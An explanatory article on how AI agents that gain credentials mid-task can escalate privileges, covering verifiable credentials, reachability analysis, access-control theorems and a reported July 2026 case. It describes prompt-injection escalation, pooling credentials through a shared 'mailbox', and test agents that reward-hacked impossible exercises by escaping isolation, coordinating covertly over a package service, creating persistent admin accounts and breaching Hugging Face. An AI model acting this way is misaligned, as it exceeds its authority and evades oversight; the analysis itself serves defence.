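# How AI agents that obtain credentials at run time can escalate harm, and how to limit it

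## What is a verifiable credential, and how does an agent obtain one while it works?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of the systems an agent deals with restrict who can use them, so it needs credentials, which are data that a system accepts as proof of identity, of an attribute or of permission. Passwords are credentials in this broad sense, as are signed tokens that let one program read another program's calendar.

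Operators have traditionally given software its credentials at installation. Agents increasingly acquire credentials and tools during a task, because nobody can list in advance every service the task will involve. This makes them more useful but harder to contain. An agent is compromised if it pursues ends its principal did not authorise, whether because of an attacker's instructions, stolen keys or its own misdirected pursuit of a task. The harm it can do depends on both its current permissions and the credentials and tools it can still obtain. One technology designers propose for giving agents credentials during a task is the verifiable credential (VC), a signed set of claims in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web.

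Authentication establishes who is acting. Authorisation settles what that party may do. A guard who compares a face with a badge is authenticating, and the list of doors that the badge opens is a matter of authorisation. Permission also differs from capability, which is what an agent is technically able to do. An agent with a payment tool has the capability to request a transfer, but the bank can still refuse it. Conversely, an agent may have every permission to make the transfer and no tool to make it with. (Security engineers also use "capability" for an unforgeable token that carries a permission, which is a different thing.)

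### The W3C model

An issuer signs a verifiable credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. In an example from W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), a university issues a degree credential, the graduate holds it, and an employer's computer system verifies it before the employer decides whether to hire. The subject is the person or thing that the credential's claims describe. The holder is usually also the subject, but not always. The current standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a parent who holds a child's credential.

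The university's work can end once it has signed the degree. The graduate can show the degree to an employer that the university has never heard of, and the employer can check the signature without contacting the university. With "Sign in with Google", by contrast, an identity provider takes part in the login. Verifiable credentials are attractive for agents that constantly deal with unfamiliar services, largely because the issuer doesn't have to take part in each check.

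Verifiers still need some way to find the right public keys. Credentials often identify the parties by decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which became an official web standard in July 2022 (W3C, 2022). A DID is a short string of text, such as did:example:123456abcdef, that resolves to a document containing public keys. Whoever has the matching private key can prove control of the DID by signing a message. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the next version, defines the controller of a DID as a person, an organisation or "autonomous software", so an agent can control one itself. But anyone can create as many DIDs as they like, and proof of control shows only that the same key is in use as last time. To judge whether the key's owner deserves trust, a verifier needs claims signed by somebody else.

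### From claim to permission

Every claim in a verifiable credential has a subject, a property and a value. In one of the W3C standard's sample credentials, the subject is a particular decentralized identifier (DID), the property is a degree, and the value is "Bachelor of Science and Arts". The issuer adds the credential's identifier and type, the issuer's identifier, and the date from which the credential is valid. It can also add an expiry date and a pointer to a register of cancelled credentials.

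The issuer then signs all of this with its private key and attaches the signature and a reference to the public key for checking it. If anyone later changes the degree to a doctorate, the signature no longer matches. The holder stores the credential in a wallet, which is software that keeps credentials safe and usually keeps the holder's private keys too.

When a verifier asks for proof, the holder prepares a presentation, which contains one or more credentials, possibly from different issuers. The holder normally signs the presentation with its own key, and the signature can also cover a one-time value so that nobody can record the presentation and replay it later. Some signature schemes let the holder disclose only part of a credential. In another of the standard's samples, a residence card includes a name, a photograph and a date of birth, but its holder reveals little more than a country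 of birth.

The verifier now looks up the public keys and checks the signatures. It also checks that the document has the required form, that it is in date and that the issuer has not cancelled it. These mechanical checks establish only that the issuer made the claims and that nobody has altered them since. As Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." If a university signs a credential for a degree that the student never earned, the credential will still pass these checks.

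The verifier then applies its own rules to the claims, and this step matters most for an agent's power. The standard lets the verifier set those rules, including which issuers to trust and for what. Sporny and colleagues describe VCs as a means of identifying subjects, and they consider it inappropriate to use the standard for authorisation without a separate authorisation framework. A VC therefore often proves an attribute, and the verifier's policy determines what the agent may do with that proof.

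Suppose an agent has a credential with the claim that it works for a hospital's purchasing department. One supplier may let any agent with this credential order goods worth up to €5,000, while another lets it only look at prices. If the second supplier relaxes its policy, the agent can do more even though nothing in its wallet has changed. An auditor who reads only the wallet will therefore miss part of what the agent is allowed to do.

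A claim can itself contain a permission, so the distinction is not absolute. One example in the standard gives its subject a permission concerning work certificates in Europe, and several designers want VCs for agents to contain narrow permissions like this. The verifier still has to decide whether the issuer was entitled to grant the permission.

### Access tokens, API keys and stolen copies

Most software today relies on simpler credentials. An API key is a secret string that a service gives to a customer, whose programs send it with every request. The service looks up the account behind the key and allows whatever that account may do. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, for calling a particular service. Programs commonly get one through OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets people give applications access to their accounts without handing over a password. Deville's *Authorising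 Autonomous Agents at Scale* gives the example of a user who connects the chat application Slack to a Google calendar. Slack receives a token that lets it fetch the calendar's events on the user's behalf.

With OAuth, a server largely decides what to permit before it issues a token. It sets the token's scope, meaning the actions and resources the token will cover. With a VC, a verifier typically makes the decision after the credential is issued, by applying its policy, and the issuer may know nothing about that verifier.

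| | API key | OAuth access token | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A secret string that stands for an account | A token for calling a particular service | A signed set of claims about a subject |
| Who accepts it | The service that issued it | Services that rely on the server that issued it | Any verifier that trusts the issuer |
| What determines permission | The settings of the account or key | Mainly the scope at the time of issue | The verifier's policy, sometimes along with a grant in the claims |
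| What a thief can do with a copy | Use it | Use it, unless the token is key-bound | Use it, unless the verifier demands proof of the subject's key |

Access tokens and VCs can be confused because many access tokens are signed documents, and issuers can sign VCs with the same techniques. Sporny and colleagues state that calling another signed format a "verifiable credential" does not make it one under the standard. The theft of a signed access token is therefore evidence about access tokens, and it applies to VCs only if they share the relevant weakness.

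A copy of any of these credentials may work as well as the original. This is true of a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has it. A key-bound credential also requires proof that whoever presents it holds a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies how to bind an access token to a key. When an application asks for a token, it signs a small proof with its private key, and the server ties the token to the matching public key. For every later request, the application signs a new proof that covers the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service refuses the request if the key used for the proof does not match the one tied to the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce this proof.

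A verifiable credential (VC) can be a bearer credential, which anyone holding it can use, or it can be tied to its subject. An issuer makes a bearer VC by leaving out the subject's identifier, which Sporny and colleagues consider suitable when the risk is low. If the issuer identifies the subject by a decentralized identifier (DID), a verifier can require a presentation signed with that DID's key, so that someone with only a copy of the VC can't use it.

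Key binding can stop an outsider from taking an agent's credentials for use elsewhere, but it does not prevent the agent itself from misusing them. Fett and colleagues describe this limit in browser applications, where malicious code running inside a legitimate application can use the application's signing key without stealing it. They think there is most likely no feasible defence at that level except to keep the code out. A compromised agent that can use its own signing key is in the same position as that code.

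### Obtaining a credential in the middle of a task

In the older arrangement, an administrator decides at deployment what an agent will need and puts the keys in its configuration. This setup is often crude. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. Even so, somebody can read the configuration and see roughly what the agent is able to do, provided it has no way to get more access.

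Suppose a company's AI travel agent, which can obtain credentials at run time, finds a hotel service in an online directory. The service's published conditions require agents to prove that they act for a registered company and may spend its money. The agent has no such proof in its wallet, so it requests a credential from the company's issuer, receives it, presents it to the hotel service and books the room. The agent's held permissions are what it can do with the credentials it already has. At the start of the day, the booking was not among these, but it was among the agent's reachable permissions, which cover everything it could be allowed to do after obtaining every further credential available to it.

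A good security argument for issuing credentials while an agent works is that they can be narrow, whereas an administrator who has to guess the agent's needs in advance will tend to grant broader permissions. Deville, who writes for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an organisation that promotes DIDs and VCs, gives the example of an agent that books a rental car to fit a flight and then has to cancel the car because the flight has become unavailable. Nobody could have known beforehand which booking it would need to cancel, and permission to cancel any booking would be far too broad. She proposes that the rental service issue a VC at the moment of booking that lets only this agent cancel only this booking, and only until pickup. The argument is sound for each individual credential, but it does not cover the total that an agent can collect.

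*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a small prototype of run-time issuance built at the Technische Universität Berlin. Each organisation runs its own group of agents, which are deployed by a component called the orchestrator. A new agent has a wallet and a DID, and the DID's public key is on a ledger that all the participating organisations can read. If the agent does not yet have a role, the orchestrator also gives it a basic credential that states little more than that its subject is an agent. The orchestrator's own DID is not on the shared ledger, so only agents in the same organisation can check its signature, and the basic credential is useless to outsiders.

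A new agent contacts an authority agent in its organisation, which issues richer credentials. To authenticate each other, the new agent presents its basic credential, the authority agent presents rich credentials of its own, and each checks what it has received. The authority agent then issues a rich credential, which can specify roles, capabilities or authorisations, and the new agent stores it in its wallet. When agents from different organisations meet, both present rich credentials, and each has to recognise and trust the issuer of the other's. The researchers do not specify how organisations should choose which issuers to trust.

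In the procedure as described, a new agent only has to authenticate to get the credential it asks for. A company that adopted the design would presumably add rules about which agent may have which role. Without those rules, an agent could use a credential that proves hardly anything to get one that proves a lot, which is the simplest case of credentials building on each other.

The prototype had two organisations with two agents each, all running on OpenAI's language models. A language model cannot compute a digital signature by itself, so the agents called ordinary software to create and check signatures. The models managed the sequence of steps by following written instructions, with uneven results.

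Agents can gain tools at run time as well as credentials. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way of connecting language models to other services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools along with descriptions of them, and an agent that connects to a new server can immediately call its tools. Half of the agents in the Berlin prototype got their signing and checking tools through MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents built with different software find each other and exchange messages. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues used it for the dialogue between their two organisations. Neither protocol fully specifies who may do what. Otsuka and colleagues observe that MCP supports OAuth but leaves identity out of its scope, and that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. A new tool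 therefore expands what an agent can do, but whether it also expands the agent's permissions depends on what the service behind the tool requires.

### How far agents use verifiable credentials in late 2026

The formats are mature, but published work on their use by agents consists mostly of prototypes and proposals. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call their system a prototype and describe the steps still missing before practical use. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026), Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues proposed a new identity framework built on DIDs, arguing that agents lack any standard definition of identity. In their survey of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. The most mature option they found for authentication was SPIFFE, which gives short-lived certificates to running programs. These certificates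 identify the program, but a separate system must handle authorisation.

The slow start has practical causes. Deville, who favours DIDs and VCs, concedes that registering DIDs affects performance, that checking for cancelled credentials adds delay, and that agents which exist for only fifteen minutes create many keys to manage. She recommends a gradual move in which organisations keep OAuth for their internal systems and give DIDs to the agents that deal with outsiders. For now, a compromised agent is most likely to find API keys, access tokens and employees' logins.

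## Why can a compromised agent gain powerful permissions so quickly?

An agent compromised mid-task keeps its wallet and can still sign with its private key. Its existing credentials stay valid until they expire or their issuers cancel them. If it requests another credential, the issuer receives a well-formed request with valid signatures from a known agent.

A valid signature proves who issued a credential, but not whose instructions the holder is now following. Suppose a company's issuer certifies on Monday that an agent belongs to the purchasing department. On Tuesday the agent opens a web page and follows instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is called prompt injection. The credential is still accurate because the agent still belongs to the purchasing department. The credential has no field for whether the agent still acts on the company's behalf, and the issuer could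 hardly fill one in, since that would mean vouching for the agent's future behaviour.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of identity and authorisation among cooperating agents, describes two ways to exploit this. In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker manipulates an agent into misusing permissions it legitimately has. In privilege escalation by prompt injection, the injected text makes the agent acquire or use permissions its task does not require, for instance by requesting a broader scope. The attacker does not need a password or have to break any cryptography, because the agent itself makes the request with genuine credentials.

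The link to the principal can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which one agent summarises a user's task for a second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The tool's operator can authenticate the caller without knowing whether the user wanted the action.

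Agents may overreach even without an attacker. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, predict that a sophisticated agent might give itself higher privileges by probing its surroundings or using the interfaces through which administrators manage access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of milder overreach with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

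### One credential as evidence for the next

Issuers need evidence before they sign a credential, and a credential from another issuer is a convenient form of it. Huang and colleagues propose that a company use its staff directory to issue an agent's first verifiable credentials (VCs), which would state who owns the agent, which department it belongs to and what preliminary permissions it derives from the person who deployed it. Another issuer can then accept the department credential as grounds for a purchasing credential, and so on. If each issuer instead had to investigate every agent from scratch, portable credentials would lose much of their purpose. But the earlier credentials don't show whom the agent now serves, so an issuer that relies on them won't know either.

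Agents can accumulate other kinds of access in similar ways. Otsuka and colleagues observe that once an agent has authenticated to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it can use every tool on that server without a separate check for each. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot read sensitive data themselves but can approve another agent's access to it. An attacker who controls such an agent can use it to raise a second agent's permissions. An agent with access to a company's files may also find an API key in one of them, gaining a credential nobody meant to give it. AI agents collected credentials during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

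*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for an agent that starts with minimal privilege and ends with full access to a system. Every call along the way is authorised, and the attack exploits no software flaw. A control that examines each request separately therefore finds nothing wrong. (An agent can also do harm by combining actions that it is already allowed to take, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, note, but that requires no new credential.)

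A compromised agent can gain powerful permissions quickly because an automated issuer can check a request and sign a new credential in seconds or less. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency by a working group on AI and identity, notes that an agent may call other services thousands of times an hour. A junior buyer who wants authority to approve payments, by contrast, will usually have to ask a manager and wait, and someone may question the request in the meantime.

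When several organisations accept the same credentials, a compromised agent can keep escalating beyond the company where it began. Crossing that boundary is currently difficult. Otsuka and colleagues note that a receiving service typically has no prior reason to trust the other organisation's identity provider, no shared vocabulary for scopes, and no way to check that the sender's delegation chain is legitimate. These obstacles hinder honest and compromised agents alike, and portable credentials are an attempt to remove them. The OpenID group recommends that services evaluate unfamiliar issuers automatically, by tracing their signed descriptions back to an authority the service already trusts. It gives the example of a personal assistant that deals with a vendor's agent, which in turn deals with a delivery company's agent. If the checks between these organisations become automatic, a credential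 that a compromised agent gained at the first can help it at the third, where the first company may be unable to see what happens.

### The growth rule

A simple procedure finds the permissions an agent can reach. It starts with the set A of credentials the agent holds. In each round, it adds to A every credential whose prerequisites are all in A, and it stops when a round adds nothing. A is then the reachable set. If there are n possible credentials, the procedure finishes within n rounds, because each round before the last adds at least one.

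*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes this procedure for capabilities such as searching for flights or booking a hotel, and the same mathematics applies to credentials. As long as the issuers' rules stay fixed, giving an agent another credential can enlarge the set of credentials it can reach but never shrink it.

The following example is invented. A company's purchasing agent starts with one credential, c0, which proves that it belongs to the firm. The company and its partners run automated issuers with these rules:

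| Credential | What it permits | Prerequisites | Time of issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | Proves membership of the firm | Held at the start | 0 seconds |
| c1 | Buying goods for up to €500 | c0 | 2 seconds |
| c2 | Reading invoices | c0 and c1 | 4 seconds |
| c3 | Changing suppliers' bank details | c2 | 6 seconds |
| c4 | Approving payments of up to €50,000 | c1 and c3 | 8 seconds |

Each rule has a plausible justification. A buyer has to compare invoices with orders, and whoever reads the invoices will be the first to notice that a supplier's account number is out of date. An agent that can both place orders and maintain supplier records seems suited to approving routine payments. An administrator who inspected the agent's wallet at the start would find only a proof of membership, but each credential takes two seconds to issue, so the agent reaches c4 eight seconds later. It can then replace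 a supplier's account number with an attacker's and approve a payment to that account a hundred times larger than the purchases c1 allows.

The two seconds are an assumption, but a longer time would make little difference. If each credential took a minute to issue, the agent would need four minutes, which is probably still too short for anybody to notice.

Now suppose that a person must approve c3 and refuses. The agent stops at c2 and can't reach c4 either, because c4 requires c3. The attacker can still make small purchases and read the invoices. If the company instead required approval for c4 and the person refused, the agent would stop at c3, where it could still redirect payments that honest employees approve. Where the company places the check therefore matters a good deal. The check also works only if the person refuses, and the company can't assume they will. Parkinson and colleagues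 cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Two of the rules in the example require a combination of credentials, so it is unsafe to examine agents one at a time. If the company splits the work so that one agent can obtain c1 but never c3, and another can obtain c3 but never c1, neither can reach c4 alone. But an attacker who controls both may be able to present c1 and c3 together, and the issuer would then sign c4.

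Spera proves the general point with the smallest possible case, in which two harmless items together unlock a forbidden third. This could not happen if every credential had only one prerequisite, because two agents together could then reach only what one or the other could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied escalation through combined capabilities for decades, and describes the paper's contribution as the formal treatment for AI agents.

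Whether two agents can pool their credentials depends on the type of credential. Agents can pool bearer credentials by sharing copies. With key-bound credentials, each agent must sign for its own, and an issuer can require that both credentials belong to the same subject. The mathematics describes the worst case, in which the issuer does not require this.

Spera analyzed 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This figure concerns tools rather than credentials, so it is only weak evidence of how often issuers would require combinations of credentials. Many ordinary business rules do require combinations, though.

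### Computing the reach in advance

With fixed rules like those in the table, a company can work out the reachable set before it deploys an agent. Each rule is a Horn clause, a statement that if certain conditions all hold, then one particular conclusion holds. For example, the rule for c4 is "if c1 and c3, then c4". Deriving everything that follows from a list of Horn clauses is an old problem with an efficient solution.

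Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of the prerequisites still missing. The counter for c4 starts at two. It drops to one when the agent gains c1 and to zero when the agent gains c3, so the algorithm adds c4 to the reachable set. The algorithm handles each credential once and never searches through alternative sequences. Its running time grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of credentials, m the number of rules and k the largest number of prerequisites in a rule. For 10,000 credentials and 50,000 rules with up to five prerequisites each, that is about 260,000 elementary steps, which a laptop completes almost at once. A company could repeat the calculation whenever someone proposes a new rule.

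Listing every dangerous combination of credentials takes more work than computing which credentials one agent can reach. If a credential has twenty prerequisites and an agent can satisfy each with either of two other credentials, 2²⁰ (just over a million) minimal combinations lead to it. But a company about to deploy a particular agent needs to test only the credentials that agent starts with, together with those of any agents it might combine with.

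The growth rule also ignores expiry, so it misses that a real agent may lose c1 before it obtains c3 and never qualify for c4. If the rules check only whether a credential is present, ignoring expiry can make the calculated reach too large but never too small, which is the right way for a safety check to err. A rule that forbids a combination, such as "no agent with c1 may have c3", is not a Horn clause. An auditor can leave out the prohibition and again overestimate the reach, though the overestimate may be too large to be useful.

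### What the access-control theorems prove

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) posed the question in a much more general form. They describe a computer system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, since one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. One of their simplest commands lets a file's owner give another subject the right to read it.

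A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, since owners often share files, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table and checking what the remaining subjects could do. In the purchasing example, the trusted subject is the person who must approve c3. Without that approval, the other rules give no way to reach c4.

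They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed instructions. Mathematicians had long known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a particular final state.

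Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of a Turing machine's tape by a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The subject for the machine's current cell also has a right over itself that represents the machine's state. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that checks for the current rights and replaces them with new ones. When the machine moves beyond the tape it has used so far, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

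The theorem rules out only a universal checker, one that would take any set of rules and always return the right answer. A particular company's rules may still be easy to analyse. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into the theorem and compared it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people routinely prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not.

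They also examined restricted systems. If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can always decide whether a right will leak. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the proof of how hard that decision is, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but the mistake does not affect the Turing-machine argument. The one-operation limit is too strict for real use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If commands cannot create anything, the question is again decidable, but it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and probably takes exponential time. The growth rule avoids this difficulty because its credentials only accumulate, whereas commands that delete rights can take the table through an enormous number of states.

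Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied one particular set of commands, the take-grant model, rather than all possible sets. They found a test whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the rules and restates the theorem. The model is a diagram with subjects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. A subject with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other has, and a subject with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects and remove rights.

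Suppose every point in the diagram is a subject. According to the theorem, a subject p can obtain a right over another point q if and only if some subject s already has that right and a path of take and grant arrows connects p to s. The arrows can point in either direction, which is surprising because a grant arrow from p to s seems to let p give rights to s but not receive any.

Snyder shows how two cooperating subjects get around this. If p has only a grant right over s, p first creates a new object, which serves as a mailbox, and holds both take and grant rights over it. Then p gives s the right to put things in the mailbox, s puts its own right over q there, and p takes it out. A reviewer who assumed that permissions flow only in the direction of the arrows would have missed this. Two compromised agents that can both write to a folder could use the same trick.

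The theorem assumes full cooperation, which is reasonable if an attacker controls every agent on the path. Snyder also found the exact minimum number of subjects that have to take part for any diagram. For a security team, that is the number of agents an attacker would have to control or deceive. Snyder defined theft as obtaining a right without any original owner granting it, and allowed for an owner who is tricked into helping with other steps, a role that fits a prompt-injected agent well.

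The trade-off for the test's speed is that rights in the take-grant model can pass from one subject to another but never combine into new ones, so the model cannot represent a rule that c1 and c3 together qualify an agent for c4. The growth rule handles such combinations, but it assumes a fixed list of credentials and has no operation for creating agents.

### Issuers that read free text, and agents that create agents

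Both methods need written rules. If an issuer instead has a language model read the agent's explanation for each request and decide whether it is good enough, there is no definite rule to enter in the calculation. The issuer may refuse one explanation and accept a slightly different one a minute later, and a compromised agent can try many versions.

Testing such an issuer with sample requests can show that an agent can obtain a credential, but never that it can't, so a cautious auditor has to assume that the issuer will sign anything it technically can. The reachable set then becomes computable again, but it may be too large to help much. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar assumption in their design, which treats any adviser based on a language model as potentially hostile and leaves the final decision to a separate issuer with fixed limits.

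Creating new agents causes a different problem. Huang and colleagues would give every copy of an agent and every sub-agent its own identity, and each sub-agent's identity would link verifiably to its parent. In the Berlin prototype, the component that deployed an agent could also give it its first credential. In the terms of Harrison and colleagues, this creates a subject and enters a right in a single command. Their simplest safety guarantee covers only systems with one operation per command, so it does not cover the prototype. The take-grant model also allows unlimited creation and remains easy to analyse, so this does not by itself make the prototype's safety undecidable.

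If a new agent can never obtain anything that its parent could not, and no rule depends on the number of agents, creating agents adds no new kind of permission. It becomes a problem when rules apply to each agent separately. A limit of €500 per agent becomes €50,000 if an agent can start a hundred others, and a ban on any one agent having both c1 and c3 achieves little if a parent with c1 can pass its work to a child with c3. A company can limit the number of agents or make issuers treat a parent and its descendants as one. Fixing a maximum number of agents makes the calculation finite, but Harrison and colleagues point out that it may still be hard.

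### Permissions on demand and standing permissions

Standing permissions, which an administrator fixes in advance, have a poor record too, though a company might prefer them given these risks. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they had. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. The OpenID group reports that people give agents their own passwords and session cookies, and that some companies store tokens valid for four months for their agents to use. It recommends issuing credentials at the moment of use and, for most operations, having them expire within minutes.

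Parkinson and colleagues describe a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a broad token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. In a reported attack on this kind of set-up, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented the attack.

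So permissions obtained only when needed leave less for an attacker to find, and the difference can be very large when an agent is idle or busy with a minor task. This argument is strong, but it applies only to permissions the agent already holds. If the coding assistant could have obtained a broader token from an automated issuer, the malicious instruction could have included a step to request one first. The narrow token would then have protected the private repositories only if the issuer refused the request.

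In the purchasing example, suppose that under the older arrangement an administrator would have given the agent c0, c1 and c2, which cover its normal work, with no way to request more. Suppose also that every issuer requires proof of the agent's key before signing a new credential, but services accept existing credentials without that proof.

| | Standing permissions | Permissions on demand |
|---|---|---|
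| Held at the start | c0, c1, c2 | c0 |
| Reachable | c0, c1, c2 | c0, c1, c2, c3, c4 |
| Available to a thief who copies the wallet at the start | Small purchases and invoices | Proof of membership |
| Available to an attacker who controls the agent | Small purchases and invoices | All of these, and payments of up to €50,000 |

Granting permissions on demand works better against the thief but much worse against the attacker who controls the agent. Even the advantage against the thief depends on issuers requiring proof that the requester holds the key. If they accepted a copied credential without that proof, the thief could start from c0 and collect the others.

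If the issuers had no rule for c3, the agent could reach exactly the permissions the administrator would have given it. Issuing credentials on demand would then be better, because the wallet would be nearly empty most of the time, each request would leave a record, and an issuer could refuse a request that looked odd. On-demand issue is more dangerous when agents can reach permissions that nobody would have granted them in advance. This can easily happen when different people write the rules and none of them has computed what the combined rules allow.

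Parkinson and colleagues propose a design that keeps the benefit of obtaining credentials at run time but limits which permissions an agent can gain. The agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, but only from an envelope, a set of permissions that its owner chooses beforehand. If the owner of the purchasing agent set the envelope at c0, c1 and c2, the agent could never get c3, whatever evidence it presented, and nobody would have to be available to refuse the request.

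A second limit, the ceiling, forbids dangerous combinations, such as exposure to untrusted text together with access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The issuer records which of these properties an agent has had since its session began, including those from expired permissions, because information the agent has read stays in its context. As the agent approaches the forbidden combination, each further permission uses more of a budget that refills over time. The amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present, so the multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any permission that would add the third.

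The proposal has not yet been implemented, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work in practice. They also consider only the credentials and channels in the deployment that the owner has declared. An owner can set an envelope for the issuers it controls, but a supplier's issuer might accept c0 and sign credentials of its own. The agent's reach would then extend beyond the envelope, and the owner may never learn that this issuer exists.

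## What happened when AI agents collected credentials in a real intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI had given them computer security exercises, some of which were impossible, and the agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. They collected user tokens, machine credentials, network keys and a signing key, and they often used one credential to get another.

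Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) calls "extremely detailed". OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They used messages and transcripts supplied by OpenAI and did not check OpenAI's report. The sequence of credentials therefore comes mostly from the two companies' accounts, which agree on the main steps but differ on some times and counts.

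### A shared credential becomes an administrator's

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet.

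The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package service and gave many of them the same credential for it. The credential was meant for fetching packages, but it also let agents leave files that other agents could read. From May onwards, they used these files as a message board. According to OpenAI, they didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the credential already allowed this. Nobody had thought of that permission as a way for agents to communicate.

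On 26 June the agents gained much greater access when a flaw in how the service renewed tokens caused it to issue an administrator token to an agent entitled only to ordinary access. The token's signature was valid because the service had signed it. An agent then used the token to create a persistent account, so the agents no longer depended on the token, since an account lasts until somebody removes it. The main text of OpenAI's report describes one such account, but its chronology lists two, created 13 and 22 minutes after the token.

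OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual traffic the next day and traced it to the test, but advised that the run could continue. They found the unauthorised account only after heavy use by the agents had brought the service down late on 4 July. They then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it without the shared credential. This ended the administrator access gained in June. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI treats the episode as a precursor to the Hugging Face intrusion.

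### Credentials that people had left in public

On 8 July, agents in the new runs reached the internet through a different flaw in the package service, so they could now look for credentials that people had published by accident. On 9 July they found a login for an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and 45 minutes later they were uploading files to the account. Over the next four days they used it to store attack tools and more credentials. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, which gave them a computer outside OpenAI to work from.

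Also on 9 July, the package service issued tokens that required no identification and were valid for a year, which is very long for a token. The agents later tried to gain administrator rights and failed, so the tokens apparently gave them no way to raise their privileges.

At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the message board, where agents in later runs could find them. These were bearer credentials, so any agent with a copy could use them.

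The 14 tokens only let the agents do what ordinary users can do, such as publish datasets, and anyone can open a Hugging Face account for that. To get into the company's own systems, the agents had to exploit flaws in the software that processes users' datasets. Hugging Face runs this software on programs called production workers. An agent uploaded a malicious dataset at 04:35 on 11 July, and three minutes later a production worker returned its internal settings, including credentials for the production environment. By 05:04 these credentials were also on the message board.

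The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 the same day, through a second flaw in the processing software. OpenAI reports that by 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers.

### From one worker to several clusters

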